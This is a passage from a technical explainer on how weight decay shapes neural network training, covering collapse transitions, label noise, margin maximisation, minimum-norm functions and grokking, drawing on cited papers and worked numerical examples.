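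| Hidden layers | As λ increases |
|---|---|
| None (linear regression) | No transition |
| One | Second-order transition at λ = 2‖E[xy]‖ |
| Two or more | First-order transition at some λ above zero |
| Infinitely many, as a limit | Zero output for any λ above zero |

Here E[xy] is the average of input times target over the data. In the two-layer example it equals s, so the theorem gives the same threshold of 2s. Ziyin and Ueda have no formula for the threshold in their deeper networks. In a numerical check, the transition occurred at λ ≈ 0.9 with one hidden layer and λ ≈ 0.3 with two.

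They also proved that the lowest penalised total never jumps at finite depth, including in non-linear networks. In the three-layer example, the total is 1 on both sides of the transition, although the training loss quadruples. A plot of the total can therefore look smooth while the network comes to fit the training data much less well.

A network with one output can collapse in this way only once. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to any number of outputs and found a separate transition for each pattern, with the weakest pattern disappearing first. The transitions are second-order with one hidden layer and first-order with more. Their exact solution assumes unlimited data, hidden layers at least as wide as the input and output, and inputs whose main directions of variation line up with the patterns to be learned.

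Once there are two local minima, the starting weights strongly affect which one training reaches. Ziyin and Ueda trained a network with two hidden layers from small starting weights (standard deviation 0.01) and from larger ones (0.3). Over a wide range of λ, one of the two starts got stuck in a local minimum. The larger weights tended to lead to the useful solution and the smaller ones to zero output.

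They suggest changing the penalty to avoid the collapse. For a network with two hidden layers, they penalise the fourth power of the norm instead of the square. Near zero, a penalty proportional to w⁴ is smaller than the 2w³ reduction in loss, so moving the weights away from zero lowers the total loss at any penalty strength. In their experiment the collapse disappeared even at very high penalty strengths, but training still took a long time to move away from zero.

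### Transitions in non-linear networks

The evidence for non-linear networks comes from experiments. Ziyin and Ueda expected their results to apply to networks that behave almost linearly near zero weights, such as those with the smooth activation function tanh. Their tanh networks showed a second-order transition with one hidden layer and a first-order transition with two. Ziyin and Ueda warn that the theory may not apply to ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

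Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, looked for further transitions before the final collapse. They trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 15 sigmoid neurons to predict some coordinates of a Gaussian distribution from the others, using 10,000 training samples. They increased λ in small steps, starting each step from the weights learned in the previous one. With a single output, the error rose smoothly for one hidden layer and jumped for two. The paper's abstract swaps these two results, but the text and plots agree with the theory. With two outputs, an additional transition appeared at both depths.

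They then applied the procedure to an MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers and cross-entropy loss. A change-point detection algorithm marked five transitions, including the final collapse. They did not work out what the network lost at each one.

In a follow-up to their earlier work, *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) trained MNIST classifiers with two hidden layers of 128 sigmoid neurons and measured the accuracy on each digit as λ increased. They found five pronounced transitions and some smaller ones. At each of the five, accuracy collapsed on one digit or on several at once. Three networks that started from different solutions at λ = 0 had indistinguishable curves of loss against λ, and a tenfold increase in the learning rate did not move the transitions. The transitions are therefore unlikely to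 be accidents of one training run.

They again explain the transitions by a concave stretch, now in the full space of weights. The penalty adds λ to the curvature of the objective in every direction, so a network can remain stable in a region where the training loss curves downwards, as long as the downward curvature is weaker than λ. Where it is stronger, the network moves to a region of smaller norm. Near the fourth transition, they measured the 50 largest curvatures of the training loss and found that the smallest of these became negative as the transition approached, which fits the explanation. Their formula for the critical λ is weaker evidence, because it is the same balance formula that gives λ from the gradient and the weights, and it holds at every stationary point whether or not a jump is near.

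These networks are small and fully connected, and Ersoy and colleagues leave open whether convolutional networks and transformers have the same series of transitions. The digits also don't correspond one-to-one to the patterns of the linear theory. One pattern can help to separate several digits, which might be why some transitions affect more than one digit.

### When the lost part of the fit is wrong labels

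A higher training loss is not always bad. Krogh and Hertz had explained that weight decay can keep a linear network from fitting errors in its targets. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) tested this on modular addition in *To grok or not to grok* by corrupting the training labels.

They used addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 possible questions, and trained on half of them. In their main example they replaced 35 per cent of the training labels, about 1,650, with random numbers. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons that square their input, and it trained for 2,000 steps with AdamW and squared error. With the training set and the corruption fixed, the outcome depended on the weight decay:

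| Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Memorised |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | Partly memorised |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Not memorised |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | Not memorised |

Training accuracy is measured against the labels, including the corrupted ones. At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true sum for the corrupted questions, so 35 per cent of its answers on the training set were counted as wrong. Its accuracy was therefore higher on the test set than on the training set.

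Even without weight decay, the network learned the rule and memorised the mislabelled training examples at the same time. Doshi and colleagues could distinguish the neurons responsible for each, because the weights of neurons that implement the rule rise and fall periodically with the input number. When they removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on the test set and on the correctly labelled training examples stayed high. When they started with the most periodic neurons instead, test accuracy fell and the network kept reproducing the wrong labels. With more weight decay, a larger share of the neurons became periodic, and at a weight decay of 15 almost no memorising neurons were left.

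This is what the frontier account predicts if the rule serves thousands of examples with the same weights, while each wrong label needs weights of its own. But Doshi and colleagues did not measure the loss and norm of the two parts separately, so the experiment does not establish that the norm each part needs is the reason. Four values of weight decay are also too few to show whether the memorised labels disappear gradually or in jumps, although the logits do change gradually across the three lower settings. For corrupted questions, the wrong label's logit is higher than the true answer's at a weight decay of 0, about the same at 5 and much lower at 15.

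Dropout, like weight decay, replaced memorising neurons with periodic ones. BatchNorm, which rescales the activity of each neuron over a batch of examples, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence on the output. With plenty of training data, the network ignored some wrong labels without explicit regularisation. But in one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, only weight decay removed the memorised labels completely. It also did so in a four-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST with corrupted labels, where dropout lowered both training and test accuracy.

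At a weight decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and reached 100 per cent test accuracy. Its weights then kept shrinking towards zero until both training and test accuracy fell to chance. Doshi and colleagues call this forgetting, and distinguish it from runs that never learn the task.

Because the neurons square their input, doubling every weight multiplies this network's output by eight, as in the three-layer linear example. Small weights are therefore nearly useless here too, and a sudden collapse is plausible. When Doshi and colleagues replaced the squaring neurons with ReLU, doubling the weights multiplied the output by about four, as in the two-layer example, and forgetting disappeared. However, they saw forgetting only with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and the linear examples do not explain this. With AdamW at their learning rate of 0.01, a weight decay of 20 shrinks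 every weight by 20 per cent per step. These settings are not comparable with the values of λ in the linear examples, where the optimum balances the penalty against the loss.

### Recognising excessive weight decay in a sweep

The average training loss is a poor guide to what a network has given up. In the two-layer example, dropping the weakest pattern adds at most 0.04 to the loss, while an all-zero network has a loss of 10.04. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) describes the same problem in language models, which learn to predict tokens (words or pieces of words). As weight decay increased, the loss on rare tokens rose significantly, while the loss on frequent tokens barely changed. The average over the training text hid most of this increase because rare tokens make up little of the text. The increase was visible in an average that gave every distinct token equal weight. For a classifier,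 the corresponding check is to plot the loss and accuracy of each class, and of any rare groups of examples that matter, against λ.

Comparing training and test accuracy helps distinguish the helpful effects of weight decay from the harmful ones. If training accuracy falls while test accuracy holds or improves, the network is probably no longer fitting errors or other peculiarities of the training set. If both fall, it is losing patterns that also hold for new data. Test accuracy also needs to be broken down by class or group, because a rare pattern has little effect on the average.

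If 35 per cent of the training labels are wrong, a network that follows the rule perfectly scores about 65 per cent on the training set. A score well below this means the network has started to fail on correctly labelled examples. If the share of wrong labels is unknown, an experimenter can mislabel a small random part of the training set and track its accuracy separately. With a suitable weight decay, the network does not fit those labels but still fits most of the rest of the training set. Some tasks may have only a narrow range of suitable values. Doshi and colleagues found this for modular addition with cross-entropy loss, where slightly too much weight decay prevented learning altogether.

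Complete collapse is easy to recognise because the squared norm is close to zero and the network gives the same output for every input. In a classifier with ten equally common classes, the cross-entropy loss is then about 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10. The final numbers do not show whether the network ever learned the task, so saving test accuracy and norm throughout each run is useful. If accuracy rises and later falls while the norm keeps shrinking, the network has learned the task and then lost it. In that case, lowering the weight decay is a better remedy than training for longer.

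Near a sudden transition, a single run at each λ can be misleading. Ersoy and Wiesner repeated their sweep, starting each network from fresh random weights instead of the previous network's weights. The collapse then occurred at a lower λ, and near that λ some networks collapsed while others found the useful solution. Running the sweep both ways shows the range of λ in which the outcome depends on the starting weights.

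## Choosing among solutions that fit the training set equally well

Strong weight decay limits how closely a network fits the training set. When weight decay is weak, the network can fit every training example, and weight decay only affects which exact fit it learns. In the limit as the weight decay coefficient λ approaches zero, squared error leads to the exact fit with the smallest norm, while cross-entropy leads to the fit with the largest margin for its norm. These theoretical results describe the global optimum of the penalised objective, which training may not reach.

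### Squared error selects the smallest exact fit

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, prove the squared-error result for two-layer networks. Suppose that some weight setting fits the data exactly. Let θ* be the exact fit with the smallest norm, and let θ_λ be the global optimum at weight decay λ. The proof has three steps:

1. The loss of θ* is zero, so its penalised total is (λ/2)‖θ*‖². The total of θ_λ cannot be higher than this.
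2. Neither the loss nor the penalty can be negative, so each of them is at most (λ/2)‖θ*‖² at θ_λ. The norm of θ_λ is therefore no larger than that of θ*, and its loss goes to zero along with λ.
3. Suppose the norm of θ_λ stayed below some value B < ‖θ*‖ however small λ became. No exact fit has a norm that small, so the lowest loss within this limit is a fixed positive number. That contradicts step 2, so the norm must rise to ‖θ*‖.

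The smallest exact fit is the point on the frontier where the curve first reaches zero training loss. In the earlier example with two weights, each weight equals 4/(4 + λ), so the pair approaches the smallest exact fit, (1, 1), as λ goes to zero. The proof only requires the outputs to change continuously with the weights, so it also applies to deeper networks.

The preference for the smaller-norm fit weakens as λ shrinks, but it does not disappear. At λ = 0.0001, exact fits with squared norms of 10 and 60 differ in total loss by only 0.0025.

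### Cross-entropy selects the largest margin

Under cross-entropy, scaling up weights that fit the training set exactly can keep lowering the loss, so no finite weights minimise it. As λ approaches zero, the norm of the optimal weights grows without limit, but their direction, meaning their sizes relative to one another, can still converge.

Directions in weight space are easy to compare when the outputs scale as a power of the norm. In a ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by cᵏ. The margin is the smallest gap, across the training examples, between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. The normalised margin γ is the margin after rescaling the weight vector to norm 1. At squared norm r, the margin is γr^(k/2), or γr for two layers.

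Once the margin is large, the loss of a two-layer network falls roughly as exp(−γr). The penalised total is then

exp(−γr) + (λ/2)r

and its minimum is at r = ln(2γ/λ)/γ. At λ = 0.001, two solutions with different normalised margins compare as follows:

| Normalised margin | Squared norm | Loss | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0038 | 0.0043 |
| 0.5 | 13.8 | 0.0010 | 0.0069 | 0.0079 |

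The solution with the larger margin has half the loss and little more than half the squared norm. If both solutions had a squared norm of 7.6, the one with the smaller margin would have a loss of 0.022, about 45 times the other's loss. Varma and colleagues' notion of efficiency is based on the same comparison.

Reducing λ tenfold adds only 2.3 to the squared norm of the first solution and 4.6 to that of the second. As λ goes to zero, the ratio of their totals approaches 2, which is also the ratio of their margins.

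The exponential is only an approximation, and the full argument has to deal with many examples and many classes. Wei and colleagues prove it for any network whose outputs scale as a power of the norm, provided that some setting of the weights fits the training set. With n training examples and C classes, they use two bounds on the cross-entropy loss of a network with normalised margin γ:

(1/n) log(1 + exp(−γr^(k/2))) ≤ L ≤ log(1 + (C − 1) exp(−γr^(k/2)))

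The lower bound counts only the worst example and its strongest wrong answer. The upper bound treats every example and every wrong answer as if it were that bad. The proof then goes as follows:

1. **The norm of the optimum grows without limit.** If the norm stayed bounded, the loss would stay above some positive number. But a network with the largest possible margin γ*, scaled to norm λ^(−1/3), has a penalty of ½λ^(1/3) and a loss that goes to zero, so its total goes to zero.
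2. **At equal norm, the optimum has no higher loss than the largest-margin network.** Scaling the largest-margin network to the same norm as the optimum gives both the same penalty, so the optimum must have a loss at least as low.
3. **The two bounds limit how far the margins can differ.** Applying the lower bound to the optimum, with margin γ_λ, and the upper bound to the largest-margin network gives, for large norms, approximately exp(−γ_λ r^(k/2)) ≤ n(C − 1) exp(−γ* r^(k/2)).
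4. **The difference vanishes.** Taking logarithms gives γ* − γ_λ ≤ log(n(C − 1)) / r^(k/2), again approximately. The numerator is fixed and r grows without limit, so γ_λ approaches γ*.

For 3,800 training examples and 113 classes, as in the modular addition experiments, the numerator is about 13, so the optimum's margin is within about 13 logits of the largest possible at the same norm. This guarantee is informative only when the margins are well above 13. At a margin of 13, the training loss is already below 0.0003.

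### Why the worst example decides, and when it does not

The theorem began with linear classifiers. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, shows that a loss leads to the largest margin as the penalty vanishes if it falls fast enough. For any fixed fraction ε, the ratio of the loss at a gap of (1 − ε)t to the loss at a gap of t must grow without bound as t grows. The exponential loss satisfies this condition because its ratio is exp(εt), and so does the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes. The hinge loss of support vector machines also qualifies because it reaches exactly zero at a gap of 1. A loss of 1/t does not satisfy the condition because its ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε).

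A small example shows why the speed matters. Suppose that, at norm 1, solution A has gaps of 1 and 1 on two training examples, while solution B has gaps of 0.9 and 5. A has the larger margin, but B is far more confident on the second example. If both solutions' gaps grow in proportion to the norm r, the average exponential losses are exp(−r) for A and (exp(−0.9r) + exp(−5r))/2 for B. For small r, B has the lower average loss because its loss on the second example is much lower. Above about r = 6.9, A has the lower average loss because B's loss on the first example is more than twice A's. Under a loss of 1/t, where t is the gap, B would have the lower average loss at every norm.

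Weight decay therefore does not always select the solution with the larger margin at a finite λ. At λ = 0.01, B has the lower penalised total, 0.0306 compared with 0.0315 for A. At λ = 0.001, A has the lower total, 0.00430 compared with 0.00434 for B. The two totals are equal near λ = 0.0019. The margins of two solutions are enough to predict which will have the lower total when λ is small enough, but calculating how small λ must be also requires the gaps on the other training examples.

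Training also stops short of the exact optimum. Wei and colleagues show that the margin still has a guaranteed lower bound if λ is small enough, though the required λ shrinks as a power of the number of examples and classes. For a two-layer network, if the penalised total is at most α times the optimum and α is no larger than 2, the normalised margin is at least γ*/(10α), where γ* is the largest possible. This guarantee is loose, since a total within 10 per cent of the optimum only ensures about a tenth of the largest margin.

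For infinitely wide two-layer networks, they also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent gets close to the global optimum in polynomially many steps. The proof assumes smooth neurons, which excludes ReLU. Neither result covers ordinary training of a finite deep network.

### Whether a larger margin means better generalisation

For networks with the scaling property, Wei and colleagues combine their theorem with an existing bound on test error. For two layers, and leaving out smaller terms, the error is at most of the order of

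X / (γ√n)

where X is the length of the longest input vector. Doubling the normalised margin improves this bound as much as quadrupling the training set. They add that the largest possible margin cannot fall when the network gets wider, because the wider network can set its extra weights to zero.

Wei and colleagues also constructed a task on which the choice of exact fit matters a great deal. Each input has d coordinates. The label depends on whether the first or the second coordinate is non-zero, and the other d − 2 coordinates are random noise. Four ReLU neurons that use only the first two coordinates solve the task with a large margin. With a small enough weight decay, the global optimum therefore generalises from a number of examples proportional to d. They compared this with a neural tangent kernel, which keeps the features of a very wide network at their random starting values and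 learns only how to combine them. The kernel needs a number proportional to d², because it fits the training labels mostly through features that respond to the noise.

In a separate experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 200 examples labelled by another network with ten hidden neurons. They used large starting weights and trained for 20,000 steps, either without weight decay or with λ = 0.001 in the convention used here. Training error reached zero within 50 steps. Averaged over 20 trials, the runs with weight decay ended with a larger normalised margin and higher test accuracy. The starting weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from weight decay, but the experiment does not show that the larger margin caused the better accuracy.

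Rosset and colleagues were more cautious about margins. They cited earlier experiments in which maximising the margin gave worse predictions than stopping earlier, and other cases in which it worked well. They left open whether letting regularisation shrink towards zero is desirable. One reason for doubt is that some training labels may be wrong, and a solution with the largest margin must fit even those, whereas stronger weight decay would have left them unfitted.

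The bound also does not fully answer the objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues that appeals to simplicity lack a foundation. It guarantees a low test error if the data allow a large margin, but it does not explain why real data would allow one.

### The largest margin in modular addition

In modular addition, the theory predicts the network's internal mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had found that their network places numbers on circles and adds the angles. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives this kind of solution from the margin alone.

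They study a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. For the question a + b modulo a prime p, each neuron adds a number u_a, which depends on a, to a number v_b, which depends on b. It squares the sum and multiplies the result by a weight w_c for each possible answer c:

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

The logit for c is the sum of the contributions from all neurons. As in the network of Doshi and colleagues, doubling the weights multiplies the output by eight.

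This cubic scaling affects the choice of norm. Replacing one neuron with two smaller copies that each produce half its output raises the squared Euclidean norm by 26 per cent, so minimising it favours a few large neurons. Morwani and colleagues instead use what they call the L₂,₃ norm, which is the cube root of the sum of the cubes of the neurons' Euclidean lengths. Splitting a neuron in this way leaves the L₂,₃ norm unchanged, which makes it much easier to construct a solution and prove that it is the best.

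Their proof needs a network θ* of norm 1 and a weighting q* of the training examples, chosen so that two conditions hold:

- No network of norm 1 has a higher average gap than θ* when the examples are weighted by q*.
- All the examples with positive weight in q* have the smallest gap that θ* produces on any example.

Together these conditions guarantee that no network of norm 1 has a larger margin than θ*. The smallest gap of any other such network is at most its average gap under q*, which is at most the average gap of θ* under q*. By the second condition, the average for θ* equals its smallest gap.

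The training set contains all p² questions, and none of them is special, so the natural guess for q* is equal weight on every question. The gap is still difficult to optimise because it compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one, and which wrong answer has the highest logit depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace the highest wrong logit with the average of all the wrong logits. The neurons' contributions then add up, so each neuron can be optimised separately. They must then check that all the wrong logits are equal in the solution they construct, so that the average equals the highest.

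They then write u, v and w as sums of waves of different frequencies. A neuron's average contribution to the gap becomes a sum over frequencies, and each term is proportional to the product of the three wave amplitudes at that frequency. The norm limits the sum of the squared amplitudes. Splitting that sum equally between two frequencies divides each product by 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71 per cent of the product for a single frequency. The neuron with the largest average contribution therefore uses only one frequency.

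One such neuron cannot treat all questions and all wrong answers equally, but 4(p − 1) of them can, if they cover all the frequencies and have suitable phases. The theorem then describes every solution with the largest margin, for any network with at least that many neurons:

- In each neuron, u, v and w are cosine waves of the same frequency and amplitude, and the phases of u and v add up to the phase of w.
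- Each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies occurs in at least one neuron.
- The normalised margin is √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1)).

For p = 71, there are 35 frequencies, the construction has 280 neurons, and the margin is about 0.00046. For comparison, Morwani and colleagues also describe a lookup table in which two neurons per question raise the logit of the correct answer to 1 and leave the other logits at 0. The table answers all 5,041 questions correctly without any wave structure. Rescaling the weights within each neuron to minimize the norm gives it a margin of 0.000076, about a sixth of the maximum. The ratio of the maximum margin to the table's margin grows roughly as √(p/2).

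They tested the predictions on trained networks with 500 hidden neurons and p = 71. Gradients become exponentially small as the margin grows, so they doubled the learning rate ten times during the 40,000 steps, from 0.05 to 51.2. They measured how much of each neuron's wave power was in its strongest frequency:

| Neurons | Penalised norm | Power in the strongest frequency | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|---|
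| Squaring | L₂,₃ | Almost exactly 100% | All, in nearly equal numbers |
| ReLU | Euclidean | Around 90% | Close to equal numbers |

The squaring network's margin also approached the theoretical maximum. The ReLU result is informative because the theorem does not cover ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron's contribution scales with the square of its weights, so the Euclidean norm is the one that stays the same when neurons share a contribution. The natural counterpart of the theorem for ReLU therefore uses ordinary weight decay, and the trained network approximately matched its prediction.

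The same method works for other tasks. In one, the label is the product of 4 particular bits out of 10, each equal to +1 or −1, and the neurons raise their input to the fourth power. The largest-margin network gives zero weight to the six irrelevant bits and weights of equal size to the other four. A trained network of 40 neurons did the same. Morwani and colleagues also treat the composition of permutations, where each neuron corresponds to one irreducible representation, the analogue of a single frequency.

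The theorem explains only part of grokking. Its training set contains every possible question, so it explains why a network that answers all the questions uses waves instead of a table, but not why a network trained on 30 per cent of them answers the rest. It also predicts that every frequency occurs, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used only 5 of the 56 available. That transformer has a different architecture and was trained on only part of the data, with ordinary weight decay. It may use fewer frequencies because its outputs scale with a higher power of the weights, in which case the Euclidean norm favours concentrating the weights in fewer components, but nobody has derived the number five from the margin.

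### What a small norm means for the function

The smallest-norm solution is defined in terms of weights, but a user of the network cares about the function it computes. For simple architectures, we can give each function a score equal to the smallest squared norm of any weights that produce it. Choosing the smallest-norm exact fit then means choosing the function with the lowest score among those that pass through the training data.

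In a linear network with L layers, the cost of a matrix is L times the sum of its singular values raised to the power 2/L, the penalty already described for large λ. It also decides how the network fills in what the training data leave out. Take a two-by-two table in which three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing from the training set. A linear network can produce any value for the fourth entry and still fit the rest exactly. Two candidates are 1, which makes the two rows identical, and 0:

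| Layers | Cost if the entry is 1 | Cost if the entry is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.47 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 6.31 |

With one layer, each entry has its own weight, so the weight norm is smallest when the missing entry is zero. With two layers, the norm is smallest when the missing entry is 1, because the completed table then has a single nonzero singular value, 2, while a zero entry gives two, 1.62 and 0.62. With three layers, the difference in norm between these two completions is larger. A small norm therefore means small singular values in a one-layer linear network and few nonzero singular values in a deeper one, and only the deeper networks extend the pattern to the missing entry.

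For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the cost measures bending. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Savarese and colleagues (2019) and Ongie and colleagues (2019) with characterising the functions that shallow networks of unlimited width can represent within a limited norm. With one input and no penalty on the biases, the calculation is short. A neuron with input weight w and output weight a contributes a line with one bend, where the slope changes by |aw|. Among the rescaled versions of the neuron, the cheapest has |a| = |w| and a squared norm of 2|aw|. The cost of a function f is therefore at least twice its total change of slope. There is one correction, because a straight line has no bends but still needs neurons. The full cost is

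2 × max(total change of slope, |slope at far left + slope at far right|)

where the change of slope counts upward and downward bends alike.

A triangular bump of height 1 that rises over a distance of 1 and falls over the same distance has slopes of 0, 1, −1 and 0. The slope changes add up to 4, so the bump requires a squared weight norm of 8. If it rises and falls over a distance of 0.1 instead, it requires 80. Fitting one wrong label in a row of correct ones takes a bump of this kind, and the required norm grows as the neighbouring training examples get closer. A smooth trend through the same points requires the same norm however densely the examples sample it.

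With several inputs, the squared weights of a ReLU neuron still sum to at least twice the product of its output weight's magnitude and the length of its input weight vector. Weight decay on both layers therefore amounts to an L1 penalty on these products, which tends to set many of them to zero. Wei and colleagues use this connection to show that, when the best margin is attainable, n + 1 hidden neurons are enough to reach it on n training examples, and adding more does not increase it.

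It is less clear which functions deep non-linear networks can represent with a small weight norm. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, summarises earlier work as showing that, for deep fully connected networks, a notion of rank extended to non-linear functions describes them only to a first approximation.

### Weight norm and the length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in a fixed programming language. A table of 3,800 random answers between 0 and 112 has a complexity of about 26,000 bits, because no program that produces it can be much shorter than a list of the answers at 6.8 bits each. The correct answers to 3,800 questions in modular addition have a much lower complexity, because a short program can calculate them. No algorithm can compute K for every function.

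Musat proves a link between K and the weight norm for one kind of network. It is a transformer that applies the same block of layers again and again, with a memory that grows by one position per step, so that it can carry out any computation a computer can. Its weights are whole multiples of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For the squared Euclidean norm, the theorem is

smallest ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

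where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K goes to infinity.

One direction of the proof gives a lower limit on the norm. Every non-zero weight has an absolute value of at least δ, so ‖θ‖²/δ² is at least the number N of non-zero weights. A program can describe the network by listing the positions and values of these weights. Each position takes about log₂ N bits and each value only a few, so the program has about N log₂ N bits. The shortest program cannot be longer than this, so its length sets a lower limit on N and therefore on the norm.

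For the other direction, Musat stores the shortest program in the network's own weights. A large matrix of zeros with a few entries of size δ can encode a message in the positions of those entries, again at about log₂ N bits per entry. A fixed set of further weights reads the message and runs it as a program. The N log₂ N bits in the weights must hold the K bits of the program, so N is about K/log₂ K. The logarithm comes entirely from the positions of the weights, because their values carry almost no information.

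This result implies that the smallest-norm network that fits the training data is close to the shortest program that fits them, provided the shortest program is long. Musat uses the same encoding to derive a bound on the test error. For a network that fits n examples exactly, the error rate is at most roughly the network's description length in bits divided by n. The bound therefore gives a guarantee for a rule with a short description, but not for a solution that needs as many bits as there are training examples.

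The theorem has several limits:

- **Looped networks.** It requires a network that can run for any number of steps with unlimited memory. Ordinary feed-forward networks and transformers with a fixed number of layers do not qualify.
- **Constant-precision weights.** The weights cannot shrink below δ without becoming zero. The theorem holds for other norms as well, when the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to any power p ≥ 1 replaces the squared norm. This is because the norm here is effectively a count of non-zero weights. In the margin theorem, by contrast, the weights are real numbers and only their relative sizes matter.
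- **Asymptotic equality.** Convergence can be slow. For a program of one million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's construction has about 375,000 non-zero entries. A better construction might need fewer.
- **Global optima only.** The theorem concerns the smallest norm that exists and gives no reason to think that training finds it. Musat also shows that drawing the weights of very wide networks independently at random does not favour short programs: the networks either have large norms or almost never produce any output.

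When training uses a penalty, Musat's result also requires a particular strength of weight decay. If the loss is the total number of bits needed to encode the training answers, that strength grows with the logarithm of the task's complexity. The optimum then compresses the data about as well as the best possible program as the task's complexity goes to infinity.

Jacot links a different measure of the weights to circuit size, which is the number of AND, OR and NOT operations a circuit needs to compute a function to within an error ε. Unlike program length, circuit size takes running time into account, because a short program may need a very large number of operations.

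The network in this case is a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Jacot does not use the Euclidean norm. In the simpler of his two measures, each weight counts in proportion to its absolute value multiplied by how strongly the output responds to it:

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

If R is small, randomly deleting all but about R²/ε² of the connections and rescaling the rest changes the output by about ε. The few connections that remain translate into a small circuit. This argument is heuristic because it relies on a linear approximation, and the rigorous proof needs a more complicated measure. Conversely, Jacot builds a residual network with a small R from a sequence of increasingly accurate circuits.

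Converting a circuit into a network and back can square the number of operations, so minimising the measure only guarantees a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest circuit's size. If the smallest circuit uses 1,000 operations, the guaranteed limit is 1,000,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. The bounds also depend on how smooth the function is, so the measure reflects both smoothness and circuit size.

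Jacot's result does not apply directly to weight decay, because weight decay penalises the Euclidean norm of the weights rather than R. Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes the Euclidean norm but leaves R the same, because the output's sensitivity to each weight changes by the opposite factor. Jacot chose a new measure because, in deep networks, the Euclidean norm loses the convexity that makes shallow networks easier to analyse. Proving that gradient descent can minimise a measure of this kind, and so find small circuits, remains a goal for future work.

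## Comparing a memorising solution with a generalising one

The margin results describe the best possible solution when weight decay is very weak. A more common problem is to predict whether a network will memorise answers or learn a rule. Varma and colleagues proposed that this depends on the number of training examples. They used their theory to predict two behaviours that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported before.

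### Circuits and efficiency

Varma and colleagues use the word circuit loosely to mean any internal mechanism that turns the network's input into logits. One network can contain several circuits, and their logits add up. Many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. For example, the algorithm for modular addition works with various sets of frequencies.

One circuit is more efficient than another if it has a smaller weight norm when both are scaled to produce logits of the same average size. The scaling is necessary because a circuit's ratio of logit size to weight norm can change with the scale of its weights. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling the weights multiplies the logits by eight while the norm only doubles, so the ratio quadruples.

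According to the theory, a network groks if three conditions hold:

1. Both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can fit the training set.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

The network memorises first because memorising is faster, then lowers the penalised total further by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one. Test accuracy rises late because of the third condition, without which the network would generalise from the start. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports such a case, in which transformers trained on enough examples of both facts and inferences formed a generalising circuit without the long delay.

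### A simulation with two lookup tables

Varma and colleagues checked that the three conditions are sufficient by replacing the circuits with two fixed lookup tables. On every training question, both tables give a logit of 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other 112. On test questions, the generalising table still gives the 1 to the correct answer, but the memorising table gives it to a wrong one. The output is a weighted sum of the two tables, and training adjusts only the weights, w_G and w_M.

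At weight 1, the generalising table has norm P_G = 1 and the memorising table has norm P_M = 2. At any other weight w, a table's norm is w^(1/κ) times its norm at weight 1, as in a ReLU network with κ layers. The simulation uses κ = 1.2.

To control the speed of learning, Varma and colleagues made each weight the product of two factors. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the other, so a small starting value slows learning down. The first factor starts at 0 for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising one. This ratio of 200 counts twice, because the second factor sets how fast the first one grows and then multiplies it. The generalising weight therefore grows 40,000 times more slowly at the start. They ran three versions:

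| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | The generalising weight starts to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and replaces most of the memorising weight. Test loss falls late, and so does the total norm. |
| P_G raised to 4, so the rule is less efficient | The generalising weight never grows, and test loss stays high. |
| Both tables start equally fast | Test loss falls together with training loss. |

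The simulation confirms the theory's logic, but it cannot show that real networks meet the theory's conditions, because the norms and learning speeds were chosen by hand.

### When the two solutions mix

The simulated network keeps some of the memorising table even after it generalises. Whether this happens depends on κ. Both tables produce the same logits on the training questions, so the training loss depends only on the total weight w_G + w_M. For a given total, the best split is the one with the smallest squared norm:

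P_G² w_G^(2/κ) + P_M² w_M^(2/κ)

Adding a little weight to a table raises this sum in proportion to P² w^(2/κ − 1). If κ is below 2, the exponent is positive, so the first bit of weight on an unused table adds almost nothing to the sum, and the optimum is a mixture. If κ is above 2, the exponent is negative, so extra weight adds less to the sum when the table already has a lot of it, and the optimum puts all the weight on the more efficient table.

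For a total weight of 1 and the norms in the simulation, the squared norms are:

| Weight on the generalising table | κ = 1.2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8/9 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

The split in the middle row is the best one for κ = 1.2. It follows from setting the costs of extra weight equal for the two tables, which gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

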